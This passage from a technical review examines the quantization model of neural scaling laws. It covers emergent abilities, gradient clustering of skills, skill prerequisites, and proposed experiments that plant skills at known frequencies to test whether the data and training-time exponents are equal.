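Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and the jump can't be predicted from the small models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.5 gets 3 per cent of answers right. At 0.8 the figure is 33 per cent, and at 0.95 it is 77 per cent. The loss per token, which is a continuous metric, falls gradually from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05 nats, so the apparent jump comes from requiring every token to be right.

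This argument is weaker against quanta than against emergence in general, because the sharp drops in Pythia were in loss, which is already a continuous measure. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues also left 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in a large benchmark collection unexplained.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly with multiple-choice questions. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one group still scored close to zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options.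 Above 20 per cent, every copy was in the upper group. The copies still formed two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution ($p < 0.001$).

The groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. This skill is a plausible quantum, and its dependence on the share of MMLU text fits the idea that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum. But the copies began with almost all of a trained model's knowledge, so the experiment tested how models relearn one skill rather than how they learn during ordinary pretraining.

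In some two-peaked outcomes, the weaker runs have learned a substitute for the skill, a possibility the quantization model does not allow for. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules equally well. The correct rule for English follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, and the other follows only the order of the words. With six layers, most runs applied the correct rule every time and a few applied the wrong one every time. Three-layer models formed a single group with an accuracy of around 70 per cent.

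The quantization model is also compatible with tasks that improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a benchmark score rises gradually if the quanta it depends on are spread widely along the list, and abruptly if it depends on only one or if they lie close together. A weaker hypothesis, that networks learn some skills in steps and improve at others gradually, would fit the evidence better than the claim that all skills are learned in steps. It would predict the same exponents, provided that progress on the gradual skills also depends on frequency.

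### Breakthroughs hidden in smooth curves

The polygenic reading implies that a token's smooth loss curve is a sum of steps, each shared with other tokens. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such steps. A training step moves the parameters by some amount $\Delta\theta$ in a space with millions of dimensions. They split this movement into components along chosen directions and estimate how much each component changes the loss on each token. For a direction $b$ (a vector of length one) and a token $x$, the change is approximately

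$$\left(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\right)\left(b\cdot\Delta\theta\right),$$

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for every token and direction. An algorithm then groups tokens whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes. One token can belong to several groups, one for each direction, so the method does not require monogenic tokens.

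Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has its own loss curve, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss largely separated the digits, but it did not separate digits that require a carry from those that don't. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. When they split the curves by direction, the best group reached 97 per cent. About a third of the groups based on the split curves had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

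They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and found groups that correspond to simple grammatical patterns. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Several groups improved suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

The polygenic reading needs this kind of evidence, but sharp components alone prove little, because any smooth curve can be written as a sum of sharp ones. The loss along one direction can also fall while the loss along another rises. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers discarded more than half of the tokens for a typical direction because their loss along it had increased. The carrying result is more convincing, since carrying is a real skill and the algorithm was given no information about it. Both models had only three layers, and the method needs many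 closely spaced checkpoints, which would take a lot of computing resources for large models.

### Searching for quanta with gradients

Michaud and colleagues had tried to find quanta in a model that had finished training. Their method rests on the idea that if a network uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the loss on both should respond to changes in the same parameters. It has four steps:

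1. Collect tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the model's parameters, and scale every gradient to length one.
3. Measure the angle between each pair of gradients, and treat a small angle as a sign of a shared mechanism.
4. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of clusters so that those within a cluster have similar gradients.

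They applied this method to 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, leaving out tokens it could have copied from earlier in the text. Many of the 400 clusters were easy to interpret. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers. In most clusters, the predicted token was always the same, but usually for a consistent reason. For a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after an opening phrase such as "a few moments later".

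If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta's use frequencies. The parameter exponent for Pythia was 0.083, so a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two values compatible.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the quantity to compare is $\alpha$, the slope's steepness minus one. A slope of −1.24 implies an $\alpha$ of 0.24, about three times the measured 0.083. Given the uncertainty, $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. The method also returned a slope of about −1.1 on parity puzzles where the true slope was −1.4. If it erred by the same amount and in the same direction on Pythia, the true slope would be near −1.5 and $\alpha$ above 0.5.

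Small samples are part of the difficulty. If Pythia had exactly 1,000 quanta and $\alpha$ were 0.083, the hundredth most common quantum would occur about 12 times in 10,000 tokens and the thousandth about once, which is hardly enough to form a cluster. Choosing only tokens that a small model predicts well also favours common and easy skills. The expected value is uncertain too, because the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit without a loss floor. If 35 per cent of the loss were reducible, the true parameter exponent would be 0.24, the value the clusters imply. The measurement is therefore weak evidence for or against the third hypothesis.

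### Skills that depend on other skills

The original model treats quanta as independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) modified the parity task to see what happens when quanta are not independent. They let an input activate several puzzles at once, in which case the answer is the parity of all their bits together. They used four simple puzzles of four bits each and one composite puzzle that combined all 16 bits. All five were equally frequent, so a ranking by frequency would place them equally, but the networks learned the simple puzzles first.

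When the training data contained four simple puzzles and the composite one, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite puzzle within two billion examples. Those that did usually needed no more than 200 million, of which a fifth were composite. When the data contained only the composite puzzle, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, about 50 times as many composite examples as had usually been enough in the mixture. The simple puzzles likely help because the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to discover a 16-bit rule directly. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real data.

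The number of examples needed to learn a skill can thus depend on what else is in the dataset, as it did for the composite puzzle in this task. The quantization model, however, uses the same threshold $\tau$ for every quantum in every dataset.

Dependencies could also separate the two exponents. Suppose that a skill with use frequency $p$ rests on $h$ levels of simpler skills, that every simpler skill is at least as frequent, and that a network starts on each level only after finishing the one below. Each level takes at most $Tp_1/p$ steps, where $T$ is the time for the most used quantum, so the skill takes at most

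$$(h+1)\,\frac{T p_1}{p}$$

steps. The amount of unique data it needs does not change, because a dataset with $\tau$ examples of the skill already has at least as many of everything below it. If $h$ has an upper limit, the extra time is at most a constant factor and the exponents stay equal. But if rare skills rest on ever more levels, so that $h$ grows as a power of rarity, learning times grow faster than data requirements and $\alpha_S$ falls below $\alpha_D$.

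Prerequisites can also make a skill appear more suddenly. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model counts as having a skill only if it has all the prerequisites from the level below and at least one concept tied to the skill itself. If a skill has ten prerequisites and a model has an independent 80 per cent chance of having each, it has an 11 per cent chance of having all ten. If the chance for each rises to 95 per cent, the chance of having all ten rises to 60 per cent. Exact-match scoring involves the same arithmetic, but here the jump is in the model's ability rather than its score.

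### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a language model will learn a skill by estimating how often the skill would help prediction in the training text. The forecast would start from a reference skill that researchers have already seen a model learn. If the new skill is $R$ times rarer, the quantization model predicts that it needs $R$ times as much unique data and $R$ times as many steps. On the parity puzzles, learning time grew only as the 0.81 power of rarity, so a skill ten times rarer would take about 6.5 times as many steps. The data and step forecasts don't require knowing $\alpha$, but a forecast of the parameters needed does, because it depends on how many other quanta are learned first.

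| How much rarer than the reference skill | Unique data | Steps, original model | Steps, 0.81 power | Parameters, if $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 6.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 100 times | 42 times | 27 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 269 times | 139 times |

The two step columns differ by nearly a factor of four in the last row. The smaller figures cannot hold indefinitely at constant batch size because of the coverage bound.

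A forecaster would first have to measure the skill's use frequency, which differs from how often its subject comes up. A page full of sums contains many tokens that a model can predict without doing arithmetic. Clustering gradients would not help, because it only works for predictions that the model already gets right. One could compare two existing models, one with the skill and one without, and count the tokens that the first predicts better because of it. But for the most interesting forecasts, no existing model has the skill.

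Equally frequent skills can also differ in difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on rows of coloured cells, where simple rules determine each cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rules were no more complicated for long rows than for short ones, but the networks went much longer without progress on longer rows, and with 512 cells they had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps. When the researchers guided the attention heads towards the right cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps whatever the length of the row, which shows that the networks had spent most of the delay finding which cells were relevant. A reference skill would therefore have to resemble the new one in how far back in the text the relevant information lies and how much of the text is relevant, as well as in its prerequisites.

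Nam and colleagues give a reason why frequency might still be a good predictor in some cases. Their solvable model treats skills as separate, yet it predicted when skills emerged in a two-layer network, where skills share parameters. They speculate that when frequencies are far enough apart, the network learns one skill after another by the same process, and only the time and data required differ. On a long list of skills, however, neighbours have nearly the same frequency, so their learning would overlap.

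Because the timing varies so much between seeds, even a good forecast could give only a probability for any one training run. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs, which are too expensive for the largest models. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a specific task, might give some warning that a skill is about to emerge. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that some abilities emerge in smaller models after fine-tuning on the relevant task. Those models apparently had the capacity but had seen too few examples.

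### What extra epochs and average loss leave out

Another pass over a dataset gives the network more training but no new examples. Suppose that a skill helps with one token in a billion and the dataset has 100 million tokens. About 90 per cent of such datasets contain no example of the skill, and sixteen passes over one of them would still show the network none. A skill that helps with one token in a million has about 100 examples in a dataset of that size. If the threshold for learning it is 800 distinct examples, further passes should not help, but if the threshold is 50, the network may only need more training, and they might. Predicting whether repetition will add a skill therefore requires knowing the number of distinct examples as well as the number of steps.

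The usual practice of stopping training when the mean test loss is lowest can prevent a network from learning skills for which it has enough data. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of parity puzzles, the networks learned some puzzles only after the mean test loss had reached its minimum and begun to rise.

Average loss is also a poor test of whether a model has a rare skill. If a skill helps with one token in a billion, a test set of 10 million tokens has only a 1 per cent chance of containing one use. More common skills can go unnoticed too. The 80 Qwen copies that split into two groups on MMLU had training losses that formed a single smooth peak, so nobody could have identified the groups from those losses.

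A loss curve can level off while there are still skills left to learn. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with 200 million tokens, the loss of ever larger models approaches a limit about 1.5 nats above the floor for unlimited data. In the quantization model, that gap comes from skills that have too few examples in the dataset to be learned, even with a larger model or more epochs.

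## Which experiments could separate the theories?

Michaud concedes in his 2026 essay that he knows of no clean experiment that could falsify the quanta hypothesis. Average loss is little help in testing it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) treats each token's loss as a drop at a particular time. On a synthetic task, the mean loss curve depended mainly on when the drops happened and much less on how sharp they were, whether the difficulty levels were equally common or their frequencies followed a power law.

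The quantization model also makes narrower testable claims. For example, it implies that a skill half as frequent needs twice as many unique examples and twice as many steps, and that extra epochs cannot teach a skill with too few examples. The table shows what four theories predict for five experiments. Its linear model has dense features with the same spectrum as the quanta ($v = q = \alpha+1$) and no label noise. With noisy labels, the linear model's exponents match the quantization model's, so exponents can separate the two only if the labels are clean.

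| Experiment | Quantization model | Linear regression, dense features | Domino model | One-third law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a planted skill rarer | Unique examples and steps both grow as $1/p$ | The same, because planted skills are sparse | Examples grow as $1/p$, steps as $p^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$ | No prediction |
| Raise $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 | $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ both rise from 0.20 to 0.50 | $\alpha_D$ rises from 0.25 to 1, $\alpha_S$ from 0.20 to 0.50 | $\alpha_D$ rises from 0.20 to 0.50, $\alpha_S$ from 0.25 to 1 | $\alpha_S$ stays at 1/3 |
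| Replace gradient descent with Adam or sign descent | $\alpha_D$ stays the same, and so does $\alpha_S$ if learning times still grow as $1/p$ | $\alpha_S$ rises until training reaches the error floor | $\alpha_S$ rises from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$ | $\alpha_S$ is 1/3 with Adam and 1 with pure sign descent |
| Find how much fresh data matches a repeated dataset of size $D$ | A fixed multiple of $D$ | A multiple that grows as $D^{\alpha}$ | A multiple that shrinks until coverage limits the single pass | No fixed multiple, and further passes keep helping |
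| Put more skills into each example | Both exponents stay the same if savings add up | $\alpha_D$ rises from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$ | No prediction | $\alpha_S$ stays at 1/3 |

### Planting skills at known frequencies

The most direct test is to insert skills of equal difficulty into ordinary text at frequencies that span, say, a factor of 1,000, while keeping the network, optimizer, batch size and surrounding text fixed. To measure how much unique data each skill requires, the researcher trains on datasets of different sizes, making as many passes over each as improve learning, and records the smallest dataset from which the network learns the skill. To measure how many steps each skill requires, the researcher trains on an unlimited supply of fresh examples and records when the network learns it.

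If the two requirements grow as $p^{-a}$ and $p^{-b}$, the quantization model predicts that $a = b$. Measuring $a$ and $b$ requires neither an estimate of the loss floor nor a power law in the data.

Facts are easier to plant in training data than skills, but one sentence can contain a whole fact, whereas a network has to infer a rule from many examples. An experiment with facts should therefore vary the number of distinct wordings separately from the number of exposures. It could compare ten wordings of a fact shown 100 times each with 1,000 wordings shown once each. Studies that plant facts have mostly varied only the number of exposures, so their results are more relevant to $b$ than to $a$.

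Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies. Each person's facts recurred, but always in newly generated text. The networks quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their loss then plateaued at the level achievable without information about individuals, before they began to learn who was born where. When everyone appeared equally often, the length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, and so to the inverse of each person's frequency, $1/p$.

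That fits the quantization model, but the effect of other people's frequencies on the plateau does not. The plateau was shorter when people appeared in the training data with power-law frequencies, and shortest when frequency fell as the 0.6 to 0.8 power of rank. During the plateau the network forms attention patterns that it uses for every biography, and they form faster when a few people appear often. The plateau disappeared when the researchers supplied attention patterns from a network that had already passed it. The time needed to learn a rare person's facts therefore depends partly on how often other people appear, so these facts are not independent quanta.

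The time spent forming shared patterns need not change the exponents. If forming these patterns takes $S_0$ steps and learning the facts about person $k$ takes $S_0 + c/p_k$ steps in total, the second term dominates for rare people. If an experiment covered only common people, the measured $b$ would be too low.

Model capacity can cause the opposite error. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained 70-million-parameter models on a mix of web text and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up more than 40 per cent of the mix, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to their share. At 25 per cent, the models needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to larger shares predicted. At 20 per cent, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when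 each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

No fixed number of exposures can explain this. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models of 360 million parameters learned invented facts with far fewer exposures, with accuracy rising steeply up to about 300 and levelling off near 1,000. Gu and colleagues attribute their result to competition for capacity. A small network lowers its loss more by using its parameters for web text than for rare biographies. They also trained a 410-million-parameter model on subsets of 1.28 million biographies, keeping the total share of biographical text constant, so each person appeared more often when the subset was smaller. The model reached an accuracy of 39.8 per cent when they kept 56.25 per cent of the people, but almost zero when they kept 62.5 per cent, although this made each person only 10 per cent less frequent. A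 planting experiment therefore needs a network with capacity to spare, or researchers will mistake a shortage of parameters for a shortage of data or time.

The capacity effect also allows a test of how skill frequency relates to model size. In the quantization model, the least frequent skill that a network with $N$ parameters can learn has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(\alpha_N+1)}$. Gu and colleagues derive the same relation from their capacity argument. They planted 10,000 biographies in 100 groups whose frequencies fell as the 1.5 power of rank, and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80 per cent. This threshold was proportional to $N^{-1.152}$. The loss on web text gave an $\alpha_N$ of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of −1.283 instead. The two exponents are close, but the measured threshold implies an $\alpha_N$ of 0.152, about half the value from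 the loss.

Skills of unequal difficulty would also distort the result. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model needed a few hundred examples to learn a simple rule and about ten times as many to learn a more complex, grammar-like one. Swapping the frequencies between runs, so that every skill is common in some runs and rare in others, can separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. The experiment also needs many skills at each frequency. *Rewriting History* (2025) finds that adding documents about a fact to the training data consistently promotes learning it but does not guarantee it.

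The test for a planted skill must also rule out shortcuts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small models trained on 1.1 billion tokens, of which up to 1 per cent were synthetic comparisons of countries by area or GDP. The models first relied on how frequent the countries were and then on their position in the question. They learned the correct method only when comparisons were common enough, and did not learn it when comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the data, or about 110,000 tokens. Test questions should therefore include cases where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Because every run had the same number of tokens, a smaller share of comparisons meant both fewer examples and less practice, so the experiment cannot show which one the models lacked.

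### Changing the power law in the data

A second experiment keeps the skills, network and optimizer the same and changes only how steeply use frequencies fall. It must use values of $\alpha$ other than 0.5, because at 0.5 the quantization model also predicts an exponent of one third, the same as the one-third law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes a convenient task, in which a two-layer network learns to reproduce each of 1,000 independent tokens. The token frequencies in that task fall as the 1.5 power of rank, which means $\alpha = 0.5$, so the experiment would need a steeper or shallower fall.

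The two theories could also both be partly right. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) considers a model in which every sub-task follows the one-third law and the sub-tasks' frequencies follow Zipf's law. If the loss on skill $k$ eventually falls as $(p_kS)^{-1/3}$, summing over skills gives

$$\alpha_S = \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1},\, \frac13\right).$$

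As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha_S$ rises to one third and then stays there. An experiment needs values of $\alpha$ both below and above one half to distinguish this combination from either pure theory.

An extreme version removes the power law from the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on random walks. They connected about 8,000 nodes at random with about 50,000 links and let a walker move repeatedly to a random neighbour. The transformers had to predict each next node. All nodes appeared about equally often, as did all moves.

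If each move were a quantum, the network would learn all the moves at about the same time and the loss would fall abruptly or exponentially. Instead, the loss followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in tokens. For the token curves, the best exponential fits had about 24 times the mean squared error of the power-law fits.

Scaling laws therefore do not require a power law in the data. The power law in language could still matter, because estimating probabilities produces a power law in the loss by itself. Barkeshli and colleagues show that predicting moves from counts of how often each one occurs gives a reducible loss that falls as $1/D$. The measured exponent of 0.75 still needs an explanation, but it describes a network refining its probability estimates, which need not involve discrete skills. The experiment is also not a fair test of the one-third law, because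 that law assumes one outcome is much more likely than the rest, while the walker chooses among about 13 equally likely neighbours.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences more like language. They generated some from the frequencies of word pairs in web text and others from small transformers trained on that text.

| Training sequences | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in single-pass tokens |
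|---|---|---|
| Random walks, about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Both exponents depend on the data, which counts against the idea that they are fixed, at least for transformers this small. But these datasets differ in much more than their frequency distributions, so the trend does not test $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. In another experiment the researchers gave the nodes power-law frequencies, and the results were similar to those for the uniform graph. But those frequencies fell only as $1/\text{rank}^{0.5}$, whereas the quantization model requires an exponent greater than 1. All the runs lasted one epoch, so they don't measure $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ separately.

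Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the power law in board games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions fell as roughly the 0.8 to 1.0 power of their rank, again too slowly for the quantization model if each position is a quantum. The researchers then varied how randomly trained networks chose their moves. With less randomness, the frequencies of the rarer positions fell more steeply, and the exponent relating playing strength to network size also changed.

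The quality of the networks' moves did not change over the relevant range, so Neumann and Gros conclude that the positions' frequencies caused the change in the exponent. However, the relation was curved, while $\alpha_N = \alpha$ would give a straight line. The experiment also measured playing strength rather than loss, and it did not vary unique data or training time.

The same idea could make the second experiment cheaper. On a synthetic task, one can change the test frequencies of the skills without retraining. If frequencies fall with $\alpha$ in training and with $\alpha'$ in the test set, the training data still determine how many quanta a network learns, but the test set determines how much the missing ones matter. The quantization model then predicts

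$$\alpha_D = \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha'}{\alpha+1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.4$, raising $\alpha'$ from 0.4 to 0.8 should double both the data and training-time exponents, from 0.286 to 0.571. The one-third law does not predict a change in $\alpha_S$.

Neumann and Gros also measured the networks' errors in judging Connect Four positions. Errors increased as positions became rarer, even though rarer positions are easier for a conventional solver, so frequency mattered more than difficulty. The increase was smooth, with no step between learned and unlearned positions, probably because different positions require some of the same skills. In Oware, another board game, the largest networks judged endgame positions better than smaller networks did, but they judged the more important early positions worse because they had partly forgotten them. The quantization model does not include forgetting. Neumann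 and Gros suspect that self-play caused it by changing the correct answers during training, so the same may not happen when networks train on fixed text.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) varied the frequency exponent from 0.5 to 2 on synthetic tasks. Networks always learned the tasks in order of frequency. But when frequencies fell steeply, wider networks used their extra capacity to represent common tasks better before they learned rarer ones. The quantization model assumes a fixed capacity per quantum, so this result casts doubt on its formula for $\alpha_N$, but not on those for $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$.

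### Changing the optimizer or the batch size

The third experiment keeps the data and network fixed and measures both exponents under gradient descent, Adam and sign descent. If $\alpha_D$ changed with the optimizer even after careful tuning of the epochs and regularization, the quantization model's assumption that the example threshold $\tau$ is a property of the skill would be wrong. If only $\alpha_S$ changed, the two exponents would be equal only for some optimizers.

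Reducing the batch size provides a check. If $\alpha_S$ is higher than $\alpha_D$ with large batches, smaller batches should lower $\alpha_S$ because of the coverage bound.

Learning rates need similar care. In the small model that Liu and colleagues used to derive the one-third law, training with gradient descent at different learning rates gave curves that coincided when plotted against the integrated learning rate. With Adam, the curves coincided only for learning rates below the best one. Liu and Gore propose using a constant measured in one run to predict the loss under other learning-rate schedules. A successful prediction would not favour their theory over the quantization model, because if a network learns each quantum by gradient descent, its progress also depends on the integrated learning rate.

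Varying how predictable the answers are would be more informative. Liu and colleagues did this over three orders of magnitude in their small model, and the power law changed to something closer to exponential decay when the answers were about equally likely. On a task with many rare skills, the one-third law predicts the same change, but under the quantization model the power law should remain because the model still has to learn the rare skills.

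### Matching repeated data with fresh data

The fourth experiment tests the predicted equality without fitting an exponent. For each dataset of $D$ unique examples, the researcher adds epochs until the test loss stops falling and records the lowest value. The researcher then trains the same model in a single pass over fresh examples and finds how many it needs, $F$, to reach that loss. Yan and colleagues call the ratio $F/D$ the effective reuse rate. Both runs use the same model and text distribution, so the loss floor cancels and doesn't need to be estimated.

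Equal exponents require $F/D$ to be the same for every large dataset. For noise-free linear regression with $\alpha = 0.4$, $F/D$ would grow 16-fold as $D$ grows a thousandfold, which should be easy to detect. Published experiments with repeated text cover much narrower ranges of dataset size. Covering a wider range is difficult because the single-pass runs need $F$ fresh tokens, which may be many times $D$.

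Adding planted skills to this experiment would test what a network can learn from repeated data. Xu and colleagues assume that repeated passes create no new rare skills, whereas Liu and Gore expect further passes to keep helping. If the threshold for learning a skill is 800 examples, the experiment could include one planted skill with 200 examples and another with 3,200. According to the quantization model, the network can learn only the second skill from extra epochs.

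*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* contains a small part of this test. Training for more epochs on the same examples improved the model's accuracy on the planted rules, so the number of exposures matters as well as the number of distinct examples. The result does not show when further repetition stops helping.

Overfitting is the main difficulty, so the researcher should track each planted skill separately from the mean test loss and tune the regularization for every dataset size. Each single-pass run also needs its own learning rate schedule, which finishes decaying when the run ends. Using intermediate losses from one long run, while its learning rate is still high, would make fresh data look less valuable and so inflate $F/D$.

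### Putting more skills into each example

The fifth experiment holds the relative frequencies of the skills fixed and varies $m$, the number of skills each example uses. This should separate the quantization model from kernel theories, in which every example carries information about every feature. In the quantization model, a larger $m$ raises the frequency of every skill by the same factor, which shifts the loss curves but does not change their slopes, as long as the reductions in loss from different skills are additive.

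For noise-free linear regression, one can estimate how large $m$ must be. A dataset of $D$ examples contains $mD$ uses of skills, which cover about $(mD)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ different ones. If each example has a single label, the dataset also gives $D$ equations. Coverage is the tighter limit until the number of covered skills reaches $D$, which happens at about

$$m = D^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the threshold is 40 skills per example for a dataset of 10,000 examples and 250 for a dataset of a million. Below the threshold, $\alpha_D$ is 0.286, the same as for quanta, and above it, $\alpha_D$ is 0.4. Comparing one skill per example with three would therefore show almost no difference in $\alpha_D$.

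The skills must not be able to replace each other, because if they could, the quantization model's own exponents would change. A task where the network predicts the sum of several independent quantities would meet this condition. Training a linear model with fixed features on the same examples would show whether the predicted change in slope appears where the theory certainly applies.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes related parity tasks built from smaller puzzles, some private to one task and some shared between tasks. In an experiment with 32 tasks, the loss on one of them fell to about half a bit when the network learned the private part, paused there, and dropped again when it learned the shared part. Here a polygenic example shows separate steps, and because the researchers know the parts in advance, they can check which one caused each drop. Each task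 combined only a few parts, so the result supports discrete learning on parity puzzles but does not test the exponents.

### Fitting errors that could imitate a result

In any experiment that compares fitted exponents, the loss floor can create or hide a difference between them. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used for $\alpha_N$, allowing for a floor nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error almost tenfold. They also found that the exponents were sensitive to which points they included, and that their reported confidence intervals did not reflect this sensitivity. A study should therefore report fits over several ranges.

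The data exponent may also depend on model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each size, most of the exponents in tokens fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. If $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_S$ are measured on models of different sizes, the size difference alone could produce a gap between them.

Synthetic tasks have known loss floors but a limited number of skills. *Effective Frontiers* uses 1,000 skills and $\alpha = 0.5$. For that $\alpha$, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.33 if the list of skills is infinite, but a list of 1,000 would give about 0.41 between the tenth skill and the hundredth. The finite list would distort the training-time exponent $\alpha_S$ equally over the same range of losses, so the two exponents should come from runs that start and end at the same loss.
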